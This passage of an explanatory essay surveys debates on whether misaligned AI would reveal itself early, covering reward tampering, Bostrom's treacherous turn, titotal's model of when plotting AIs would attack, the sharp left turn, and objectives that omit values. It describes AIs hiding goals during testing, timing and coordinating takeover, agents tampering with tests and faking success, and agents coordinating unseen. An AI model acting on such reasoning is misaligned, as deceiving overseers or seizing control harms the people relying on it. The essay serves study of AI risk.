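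Extra protection also matters less once the agent is fairly safe. For the far-sighted agent, removing the last 1-in-10,000 risk would raise the value only from 909 to 1,000. If each extra layer of defence reduced its reward, it would eventually stop building. Cohen's agent never stops because using energy doesn't reduce its reward. People feel that spending energy is bad, he said, but it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent. If someone managed it, the agent might settle for a modest fortress, but this could still be dangerous for anyone who tried to get in.

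Whether a wireheading agent would stop after cheating therefore depends on how far ahead it looks, how hard it is to protect its reward, and how likely people are to interfere. Cohen accepts that his argument doesn't apply to a sufficiently short-sighted agent, because even a small experiment with its reward would use up much of the time it cares about. He notes that developers already train some agents to be this short-sighted. But such agents are less useful for long projects, which many companies want AIs to carry out.

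### Whether trained systems want reward

Bach and Cohen both assume that the AI seeks reward, though they disagree about what it would then do. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this assumption is usually a mistake. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't normally produce one.

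In Turner's account, reward shapes an agent, but the agent need not care about it. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the reward, which at that point is probably about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, nothing in its training has made it want the button pressed. It may also foresee that if it pressed the button itself, it would come to care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. If it cares about tidying up, it will leave the button alone.

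An obvious objection is that training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, and agents that want reward should be good at collecting it. Turner replies that training equally favours agents that seek anything that reliably accompanies reward. If agents are rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours those that seek reward, the goal or red things. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main aim.

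Turner limited his claim to model-free policy gradient methods, which use reward to adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without giving it a separate world model for planning. He conceded that AIXI would kill everyone and then wirehead forever, because it is designed to maximise reward, but he doubted that training would produce anything like AIXI. He also allowed that trained agents might want reward a little, as some people do.

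Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to discover what raises the score in each new game and then do more of it. Cohen considers this the same as trying to maximise reward, whatever deeper motive the agent may have. He finds it very hard to believe that an AI could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

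But an agent can chase the score in a video game without wanting to seize control of the score everywhere else, just as a person can play hard to win at chess without wanting to bribe the referee. Cohen agrees that a system trained only on chess would probably just want to win at chess, because the idea that its reward comes from a computer somewhere on Earth is much more complicated. He expects otherwise of AIs that work in the real world and already need to understand computers and cameras. The disagreement is largely about his third assumption, that an advanced agent would seriously consider that its reward comes from the signal itself.

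Language models weaken Turner's original argument. He had pictured an agent that learned to care about other things long before it knew what a reward was. A language model learns about rewards, and about AIs that seek them, from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. Turner has since said that reward-seeking AIs are more likely than he thought in 2022, partly for this reason.

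He still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce a true reward optimizer. When current models cheat, they mostly find unintended solutions to the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and rarely touch the reward signal. When researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward editing its own reward function, the model edited it in well under 1% of trials.

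A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If it writes that some step will earn a higher reward, it may want the reward for its own sake or only as a means to something else. It may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AIs. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to give models a clear choice between the reward and the task in many different settings and see which they choose.

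If Turner is right, an AI is less likely to build defenses around its reward signal, as Cohen describes, but also less likely to hack its reward and then stop. No single number would permanently satisfy an AI that has learned to want tidy rooms or passing tests. It might still try to control the process that assigns its rewards, because further training could change what it wants. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who calls this seeking power rather than seeking reward.

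## The case that faulty AIs would fail early and visibly

People could still be fairly safe from an AI with a wrong goal if the flaw showed while the AI was weak, even if the AI kept its abilities and cheating didn't satisfy it. They would see it misbehave, switch it off, and learn from the failure before building a stronger one. Whether this is likely depends on how such an AI would behave while people could still stop it.

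### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects an AI with a flawed objective to behave well during testing. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, he imagines a period in which AIs drive trucks and control military drones. Occasionally a truck swerves into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer, so people conclude that smarter AIs are safer. A research team then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out, with catastrophic results.

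Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to reshape the world to suit its own values. The people in his story were right about weak AIs, but the trend toward more cooperation reverses at some level of intelligence.

The AI's goal need not change at that point. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains that a weak agent often gets more of what it wants by trading and cooperating than by fighting. Like Cohen's reward-seeking agent, it also has reason to seem friendly while people can still shut it down. Neither reason applies once the agent can take what it wants by force and resist being shut down.

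The turn can happen because the AI knows early on that its goals differ from people's and hides this until it is strong, or because it discovers a new way to achieve its goal. Bostrom's example of the second is an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If people could still stop it at that point, it might keep the idea to itself. But if it were already too strong to stop, it would never have needed to deceive anyone, so no test of its honesty would have found anything wrong, as with Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine.

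Bostrom also warns that an AI might fail visibly on purpose, so that engineers would think they had learned something important and trust their next system too much. It could accept being shut down if it expected the next system to have similar goals. This would take very sophisticated planning from an AI that people could still control, so it is a less pressing worry than the electrodes.

### Holding values and faking them

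Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI, thinks Bostrom presents a treacherous turn as likely when it is only possible. In *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) agrees that nobody can rule out such a turn, but sees no reason to expect that outcome in particular. He suggests studying AIs below human level to find out when they turn on their creators and whether a closer relationship with those creators makes a difference.

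In 2016, Goertzel's *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* went further and argued that an AI would probably acquire the values it was taught. He also made the argument in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His "Value Learning Thesis" concerns an AI that grows from below human level to human level while people teach it human values consistently and thoroughly, both in the abstract and through their everyday dealings with it. The AI has little computing power beyond what it needs to do as its teachers ask. Goertzel thinks such an AI will very likely act on human values and judge other people's actions by them.

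Goertzel starts from a premise he shares with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that human values are complex. They take this to mean that an AI is unlikely to end up with human values by chance. Goertzel adds that complex values are also hard to fake, because a liar has to keep a growing number of stories consistent, while someone who holds the values can just act on them. He points out that people who live in a foreign culture often come to adopt it sincerely. He also mentions mirror neurons, brain cells that he believes help people understand others by reusing the processes that run their own minds. This saves effort, and he thinks it works best between minds that share values.

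Goertzel accepts that his thesis may hold better for some AI designs than others, and he calls the justification for it very weak at this stage. He recommends that developers favour the designs for which the thesis holds best.

Faking good values may be easier than he suggests. A useful assistant already has to predict what people will approve of. To fake good values, it would also need some idea of when people are watching, but it wouldn't need to invent a second personality. The condition about computing power is also hard to meet, because a model that can solve difficult programming problems has plenty of capacity to spare when someone asks it for a recipe. *Treacherous Turn* adds that many tasks reward an AI for general capability, while few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. Training could therefore produce the skills needed for deception before the right values.

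### How long the flaw stays visible

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's alternative the "sordid stumble". In this scenario, an AI that lacks the values people want reveals this through its behaviour before it can deceive them.

Baum and colleagues divide the treacherous turn into three stages. At low intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks, so its wrong values make no difference. At an intermediate level, it realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on those values, and finds that it can pretend to share theirs. At a high level, it takes control. Goertzel disputes the middle stage. He expects the AI to do something people dislike before it has learned that they dislike it or how to fake better behaviour. People would notice while they were still smarter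 than the AI and in charge of it.

The argument depends on how long an AI is able to misbehave but unable to hide it. Suppose developers test an AI once a month, and each test during that period has a 20% chance of exposing its bad values. They have a 93% chance of catching the problem if the period lasts a year, but only a 20% chance if it lasts a month. Even the 93% figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each test still has a 20% chance of catching a problem the earlier ones missed.

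Faster progress or an AI that learns to deceive early would shorten the period in which faulty AIs fail visibly. People can also miss the chance to catch a faulty AI during this period, as Baum and colleagues note that even one with little skill at deception could succeed if nobody was trying hard to catch it.

They gave the sordid stumble a weight of 0.9 and the treacherous turn a weight of 0.1. They reasoned that AIs could already learn complex tasks such as recognising faces, but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They said they had little confidence in these figures and offered them mainly as an illustration. The stumble makes little difference in their risk model, because containment also depends on other things, such as how quickly the AI improves. They put the chance that people fail to contain an AI at 60% if Bostrom is right about this stage and 50% if Goertzel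 is. With their other estimates unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is about 30% in the first case and 25% in the second.

Their reasoning about face recognition is also out of date. A language model learns from text how people lie and what they disapprove of before anyone gives it tools. It may therefore be able to recognize that an action is unwelcome before it can take that action. Goertzel expects the reverse order. Deceiving people about a single task also takes little skill. The command-line agents mentioned earlier sometimes faked success on tasks they had failed.

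On the other hand, those researchers detected the fabrications, and the Qwen Team could count the times its agents tampered with tests. Current coding agents often reveal their flaws long before they could do anything catastrophic, as Goertzel would expect. But nobody can count the flaws that went undetected. His argument also doesn't cover an AI that has not yet thought of electrodes, because that AI has nothing to hide and so can't give itself away by hiding it badly.

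### The most overconfident AI acts first

Bostrom and Goertzel mostly discuss a single AI. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) argues that if there are many AIs, people might get a warning even if nearly all the AIs are excellent liars, because an AI that is good at hiding its plans may still be bad at judging when to carry them out. The title refers to a World of Warcraft video in which a player charges into a fight while his team is still planning it and gets everyone killed.

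If an AI trying to take over the world attacks too soon, people will defeat and delete it. But waiting is risky too, because people may discover its plans or shut it down, or a stronger AI with different goals may arrive. The right moment is very hard to work out, since it depends on how billions of people would react and perhaps on technology that nobody can test without attracting attention. titotal thinks some AIs will get this badly wrong, because highly intelligent minds can still be foolish. Isaac Newton, for example, spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical numerology.

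In titotal's toy model, 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of winning, say 80%. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of the AIs guess between 8 and 12.

The AI with the lowest guess attacks first. The average value of the lowest of *n* independent guesses is

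10 − 2*c*ₙ

where *c*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 1,000 AIs, *c*ₙ is about 3.24, so the first attack comes after about 3.5 years on average. The most common result in titotal's simulations was slightly later, at about 3.8 years. Either way, the first attacker has had well under half the preparation it needed, although the AIs' average guess is exactly right.

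At least one AI is likely to attack too early even if there are only a few. With 10 AIs, the first attack comes after about 6.9 years on average, and the chance that none of them attacks too early is about 1 in 1,000. With 3, the first attack comes after about 8.3 years on average, and the chance is 1 in 8. titotal doubts that there would be so few, especially if successive versions of a model count separately. The most advanced version might have been able to conquer the world, but an earlier one might rebel too soon and get the company shut down.

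A second simulation spreads the AIs' release over five years. As the technology improves, the preparation an AI actually needs falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about that time falls from 3 years to 1. The earliest AIs are therefore the worst forecasters and also have a head start. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

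### When AIs share the same mistakes

The model assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes, as it might if developers had trained each one differently. But thousands of the AIs in use may be copies of a single system. If that system underestimates its chances of success, its copies will tend to do the same, and perhaps none of them will act too early.

The following calculation, which is not titotal's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose any two AIs' guesses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Each guess is then

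10 + 2(√ρ × *S* + √(1 − ρ) × *I*)

Here *S* is an error that all the AIs share and *I* is an error specific to one AI, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each AI is individually as accurate as before. The most overconfident AI differs from the rest only in its individual error, so the first attack comes, on average, after 10 − 2√(1 − ρ) × *c*ₙ years.

| Correlation between guesses | 1,000 AIs | 10 AIs | 3 AIs |
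|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.9 | 7.9 years | 9.0 years | 9.5 years |

At a correlation of 0.9, the first of 1,000 AIs attacks after about 8 years on average, roughly when the first of four independent AIs would. In about one case in seven, even the earliest attacker has prepared for the full 10 years or longer. The average gap between the first attack and when a typical AI would attack shrinks from 6.5 years to about 2, so people have less time to act on the warning.

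Nobody knows how correlated the AIs' errors would really be. Copies of a model may see different information and reach different conclusions, which would lower the correlation, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, which would raise it. If the shared error is optimistic, all the copies may attack far too early and at about the same time.

titotal also expects AIs that forecast badly to be bad at conquest, so people could easily defeat the first one to attack. This argument is weaker if the AIs are copies of one another, because the first to attack may be just as capable as the others and simply have made a more optimistic estimate of its chances.

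### Ways the warning might not come

An AI might improve itself so quickly that it went from harmless to unstoppable before any other AI had time to attack. titotal concedes that the argument would fail in that case, but considers such rapid self-improvement extremely unlikely. Even if rapid self-improvement is possible, it might begin only above a certain level of capability, and weaker AIs might attack before any AI reached that level. This reply works only if AIs below that level are capable of a serious attack and unwise enough to try one.

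AIs might also cooperate, and the patient ones might restrain or destroy the hasty ones. titotal thinks AIs with different training would struggle to trust one another. If one in ten were irrational, the other nine couldn't count on everyone keeping a deal, and any of them might gain by breaking it. People might also detect the conspiracy. These are reasonable doubts about an alliance of very different AIs, but copies of one model might have the same goals and little reason to betray each other. Copies that shared goals would also have less reason to hurry, since they wouldn't threaten each other. The agents at OpenAI that set up an unauthorised message board were not planning to take over the world, but they did coordinate for a time without anyone noticing.

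Extreme caution could also prevent a premature attack. An AI that knew its estimate was unreliable might wait until it was 99.999% sure of winning. In the original model, if every AI waited 6.5 years longer than it thought necessary, the first attack would, on average, no longer be premature. At a correlation of 0.9, they would need to wait only 2 extra years. titotal replies that a single impatient AI would be enough to cause an early attack. An AI that cared enormously about winning might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of success, particularly if it expected a better model to replace it soon. titotal doubts that such single-minded AIs will exist, but thinks other motivations could lead to similar gambles.

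If taking over looked hard enough, though, even the most overconfident AI might decide to prepare for decades. titotal tested this by simulating AIs released over 50 years. In that time, the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their estimates of it fell from 10 years to 0.1. This time, the early AIs were still preparing when much better ones appeared, correctly estimated that they needed only about a year, and attacked successfully. When titotal reduced the starting figure from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. So people would get no warning from a failed early attack if AIs improve quickly and the early ones' estimates are not too far off. titotal thinks this combination is unlikely, and adds that people would at least have decades to uncover the plots.

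A weak first attack might also reassure people more than it frightened them. titotal thinks a series of increasingly serious attacks would overcome that reassurance. This depends on how people respond to early failures.

### AIs that are not trying to take over

In titotal's model, every AI already wants to take over the world and only has to decide when to try, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to want this. titotal points out that the number of warnings depends on this likelihood. If nearly every advanced AI wanted to take over, people should expect many failed attempts. If very few did, there might be no attempts to learn from, but there would also be many well-behaved AIs to help against the few. Training might even remove all the malicious ones, though it can only select against behaviour that somebody detects.

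Most of the flawed systems discussed so far have no such ambition. A coding agent that searches a filesystem for hidden tests has, at most, the goal of passing them, so it has no hidden plan to reveal by acting too soon. It could still cause serious harm if passing the tests ever required a dangerous skill, and the model gives no reason to expect a smaller accident first.

For AIs like this, titotal relies on different arguments. One is that people will misuse AI for modest crimes before anyone can use it to conquer the world. Taking over a large company is much easier than taking over the planet, and far more people would like to do it. If an AI helped someone topple one country's government, neighbouring countries would certainly notice.

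Even an AI with good values could make a terrible mistake. A military drone might identify paintball players as enemy soldiers, or a delivery system might misread a label and send smallpox to a food laboratory. titotal expects the public to react to deaths like these much as it would to a deliberate attack. But engineers could prevent a repeat by making the drone better at recognising soldiers, without examining what it was trained to pursue. In Bostrom's story, accidents of this kind persuaded people that smarter AIs were safer.

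## The case that competent pursuit of a narrow wrong goal is enough

Engineers who make a drone better at recognising soldiers improve its skill without changing its goal. People who expect catastrophe from competent AIs think much of AI development works like this. On their view, an AI is dangerous if its goal leaves out something people care about and it has enough skill to do great damage while pursuing that goal, even if it isn't malicious or good at everything.

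### Why skill might grow while the goal stays wrong

In the earlier pump example, experience corrected an AI's beliefs but not its final goal. Soares (2022) bases a forecast on a similar asymmetry in *A central AI alignment problem*.

Soares thinks that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons share a simple underlying structure. He pictures good capabilities as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. In this picture, the AI's goal is a "free parameter". The same reasoning skills serve almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable force pulling the goal toward what people want.

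Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive, which served that end well at the time. When their descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly anyone wants to replace the enjoyment of a good meal with a calculation about reproductive success.

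He expects AIs to go through a similar change, which he calls a "sharp left turn". At some point an AI's skills begin to work far outside the situations it was trained in, but its good behaviour does not carry over. He imagines a company that has trained its AI in many games and simulations to follow instructions, accept being switched off and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, was easy. Then the AI's abilities jump, and it can see that being switched off would prevent it from achieving nearly anything it might want. This reasoning overrides the habits it learned in training.

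Soares admits that most of the evidence he would expect before the turn has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AIs pass certain levels of capability without a turn. AIs have become far more capable since 2022, and the sudden, general collapse he describes hasn't obviously happened. That counts somewhat against him, but he never said exactly where the turn would come.

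### Whether values carry over too

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans pulled ahead of other animals for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Evolution can pass on only small changes in genes. Human culture got around this by letting each generation teach the next.

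Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters their culture. This assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model.

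He also rejects the comparison between condom use and an AI that goes wrong after training, because each person's brain learns afresh from its own rewards, and none of those rewards is for passing on genes. Modern and ancient humans are therefore more like two separately trained systems than like one system that behaved well in testing and badly in use.

Pope expects the methods developers use to shape an AI's behaviour to keep working after most improvements in its capability. He lists eight such methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects none of the methods to clash catastrophically with any of the advances. For example, training a model on human feedback should still work, with some adjustment, when developers change the model's size or the way it looks up documents. He is more worried about AIs that repeatedly choose or write their own training data, because a model gets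 its values largely from its data and small distortions could build up.

One reply is that the advances on Pope's list are fairly small, while people who fear a sharp left turn have much larger ones in mind. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* also objects to his conclusion that forecasters should stop using evolution as evidence altogether. Explaining one development in human history doesn't make the whole history irrelevant, and few historical comparisons would survive such a strict rule. Pope's account weakens the case for a sudden leap, but it gives less support to the idea that a gradual rise in skill would bring the right goals with it.

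Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, takes the optimistic argument further, arguing that values are likely to generalise better than skills. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a collapsed bridge without being able to design a sound one. A language model learns what people approve of before anyone gives it a task, so it may recognise a bad outcome even in a field where it can't yet achieve a good one.

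This is a good reason to expect an AI to know what people value, but as Loosemore's critics pointed out, it may not act on that knowledge. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an online post, argues that training favours simple solutions, which helps an AI that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but helps much less with acting on human values. On this account, the main danger isn't that the AI is confused about what its supervisors want. Skill also nearly always raises the training score, while good values raise it only where the score happens to reflect them.

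*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, suggests that the two sides are partly thinking of AIs with different amounts of human supervision. If people check each piece of an AI's work, its ability to recognise what they want is useful, and they correct its mistakes. An AI that spends months developing ideas nobody has examined gets no such correction. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Its distinction between levels of supervision makes the disagreement easier to test, because researchers can vary an AI's supervision and see whether its behaviour changes.

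### An objective that leaves something out

An AI's flawed goal can look fine for a long time, even if it never changes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical account of how this happens.

In their model, people care about *L* features of the world and always prefer more of each. A robot's score depends on only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can't increase one feature without reducing another. Each feature has a lowest possible level. The robot changes the world gradually, and its score either eventually reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

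If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its score ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could have reduced the feature a little more and used the freed resources to raise its score. This may be harmless if the lowest level is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. More precisely, for every level of value *u*, the possible states worth at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set. Second, at least one missing feature must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

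They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they score the system on only the first two. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices more diversity and well-being. The same happens whichever two features the designers choose.

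A smaller example, which isn't from the paper, makes the turning point easy to see. Suppose people care about two things, *a* and *b*, and value them at

V = ln *a* + ln *b*

The logarithms mean that each extra unit matters less when people already have plenty. There are 100 units of resources to divide between *a* and *b*. The system's score equals *a*. The system starts with 25 units in each, so half the resources are unused.

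| What the system has done | *a* (its score) | *b* | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25 | 25 | 6.44 |
| Used half of the spare resources | 50 | 25 | 7.13 |
| Used all of the spare resources | 75 | 25 | 7.54 |
| Begun taking from *b* | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| Taken nearly all of *b* | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| Taken nearly all of what remained | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

As *b* approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the value to people, while the score rises at every step. People don't become worse off than they were at the start until *a* passes about 93.3, when the system has made 91% of the progress it can make on its score. A weak system might never get that far, and its owners would be pleased with it.

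The system never malfunctions in this example. It doesn't get stuck in a loop, lose skill or cheat, and it has no reason to hide anything. Someone measuring *b* could foresee the problem, but the designers would probably have included *b* in the score if it were easy to measure.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If a law or a physical barrier kept *b* from falling below 20, the system would stop at *a* = 80 and the value would be 7.38, which is higher than at the start. The model also assumes that the score never changes and that the system eventually pushes it as far as possible. Many real systems don't fit these assumptions, because they stop after finishing a task or because somebody adjusts them when complaints arrive.

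Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose remedies based on these weak points. One is to stop the system from changing anything its score doesn't mention. With *b* fixed at 25, the system uses the spare resources and stops at a value of 7.54. But designers would have to protect many features, including ones they hadn't thought of.

The other remedy is to keep changing the score. At *a* = 75 and *b* = 25, one more unit of *b* adds about three times as much value as one more unit of *a*, so people should now reward the system for increasing *b*. If it moves resources from *a* to *b* without wasting any, the value rises to its maximum of 7.82 when both reach 50. People then have to stop the system or change its score again. This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their attempts to redirect it.

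### How much designers would have to specify

Designers could also try to write a better score at the outset. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences a score must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it. They study scores that depend only on outcomes. Such scores are attractive because a designer can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the AI may choose methods that nobody considered.

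They define catastrophe by comparing two uninformed systems. A robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal may rearrange the world into something people couldn't live in. A catastrophe is an outcome worse than a threshold between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, so an AI that broke down would cause no catastrophe.

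Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes safety simulations. Most outages happen because sensors detect a dangerous reading and shut down part of the grid to protect it. The agent therefore loosens the limits that trigger these shutdowns and alters the simulator so its code still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of an enormous blackout grows. An incompetent agent couldn't do this because it would struggle to get any software change accepted.

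Designers could ban these particular tricks once they had seen them. To be safe against all of them in advance, Marklund and colleagues prove, the score must contain at least this much information about people's preferences:

(1 / *p*) × D(*v*, ε)

Here *v* is the value below which an outcome counts as a catastrophe. ε is the average value people would get from a capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half the standard deviation of that value. D measures how different *v* and ε are when treated as probabilities, and grows as ε shrinks. *p* is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If *p* is small, many good outcomes will be unattainable, so the score has to identify plenty of alternatives.

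Marklund and colleagues think the total would be unmanageably large for a coding agent. A single outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which could take terabytes to write down, and the score might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The formula can also give much smaller numbers. If *v* is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes. The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. An extended version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. People, and models trained on their writing, generalise much more flexibly. The theorem describes the danger precisely, but it doesn't show that real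 AIs meet its conditions.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation does better than doing nothing, even with a poor score. In the example with *a* and *b*, this would mean stopping the system at about 75. They leave open whether their results apply to AIs that developers train for a while and then release without further training, as most companies do. Such an AI isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were.

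### Dangerous skill in one domain

Soares forecasts an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, but the agent that runs the electricity grid needs to understand little beyond software and the grid. If one dangerous skill is enough, an AI could cause a catastrophe while being bad at many things people find easy.

Abilities may well develop this unevenly, because some tasks leave more room than others for improving on human performance. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, says noughts and crosses leaves none, since no machine can beat the best human players more often than they beat each other. She also doubts that an AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She expects much more room in contests, where any advantage over an opponent helps, and in work limited by thinking speed.

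Breaking into computers seems to have both features, since attackers compete with defenders and much of the work is studying software. It also doesn't require mastery of bioengineering or psychology. But defenders can use AI too. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, which leaves the balance between them much as it was before.

An AI therefore probably doesn't have to be competent at everything to be dangerous. This doesn't mean that a catastrophe is close. The agent on the electricity grid is only a thought experiment, and an AI also needs a reason to use its skill destructively. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no particular reason to disrupt a power station unless the station affects its score.

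### Weak, short-term and slightly wrong goals

Grace collects many reasons to doubt that an advanced AI with imperfect goals would destroy humanity. Several concern the kind of goal the AI would have.

An AI may pursue a goal only weakly. Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It tidies the house reliably, but it doesn't look for strange new ways to do so or try to become more single-minded. She thinks many buyers would prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways. If strongly goal-directed AIs tend to cause damage, companies have a commercial reason to avoid building them.

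The coding agents that Gui tested fit this picture only partly. When one route to the hidden answer failed, they tried others, which a fixed set of reflexes would not do. But they did this within a single task, and nothing suggests that they had a general goal of finding hidden answers. They seem to lie between Grace's tidying robot and an AI that would do anything for its goal.

Grace also argues that an AI needs long-term goals before it has any reason to take over the world. A person who cares only about winning a timed chess game won't use the time to raise money to invest in better chess. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so they may not pay for AIs that do. This is a strong argument against expecting a takeover, and it resembles Cohen's concession about short-sighted agents. It applies less to narrower harm, because an AI can break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon.

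Grace's argument about small errors is stronger than it may first seem. Yudkowsky has warned that leaving one component, such as boredom, out of human values could produce a terrible future. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AIs that learn from photographs rarely do. An AI that learns values from examples might likewise give some values slightly too much or too little weight without omitting any. People also disagree about values, and most wouldn't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe.

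The earlier example supports her. Suppose the system maximises ln *a* + *w* × ln *b* instead of ignoring *b*. The correct weight *w* would be 1.

| Weight the system gives to *b* | Final *a* | Final *b* | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 7.71 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 6.72 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 4.59 |

People lose very little if the weight is halved. The weight has to be about 14 times too small before they end up worse off than they were at the start. The loss becomes unlimited only when the weight falls to zero.

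Whether real AIs' objectives contain small errors or leave things out probably depends on how developers train them. A model that learns from human writing will have encountered nearly everything people care about. A score based on passing tests leaves out most of that, including whether the agent used other people's passwords without permission. Grace herself allows for a worse possibility, in which training accidentally produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended values. Its real goals could be very far from human ones, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

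### Causing harm and keeping control

An AI skilled enough at hacking to black out a country's electricity could do terrible damage, but it might not be able to take over the country. To keep control, it would have to stop people from repairing the grid, disconnecting the AI and turning to other systems for help. It would also need power and working computers for as long as it meant to last.

Grace's remaining arguments mostly bear on this harder task. She doubts that individual cleverness explains why humans dominate other species. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. She attributes the difference to the knowledge people have accumulated and shared, and to their ability to cooperate on a large scale. She points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a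 hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

An AI slightly more intelligent than any person wouldn't automatically have the power of a whole society. It might also lack money, legal rights and people's trust. For most goals, taking over the world would take an absurd amount of effort. Grace imagines AIs that try to increase Amazon's market share and sell people far too much, without murder ever seeming like the best strategy. Large corporations already pursue goals that differ from the public's and have abilities far beyond any individual's, but she notes that people don't generally expect them to wipe out humanity.

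These comparisons have limits, some of which Grace points out. AIs may be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another, and they could eventually do more thinking in total than humanity does. Corporations also consist of people, who can refuse to carry out a plan or report it to the police. Grace thinks the risk to human survival is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be confident that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

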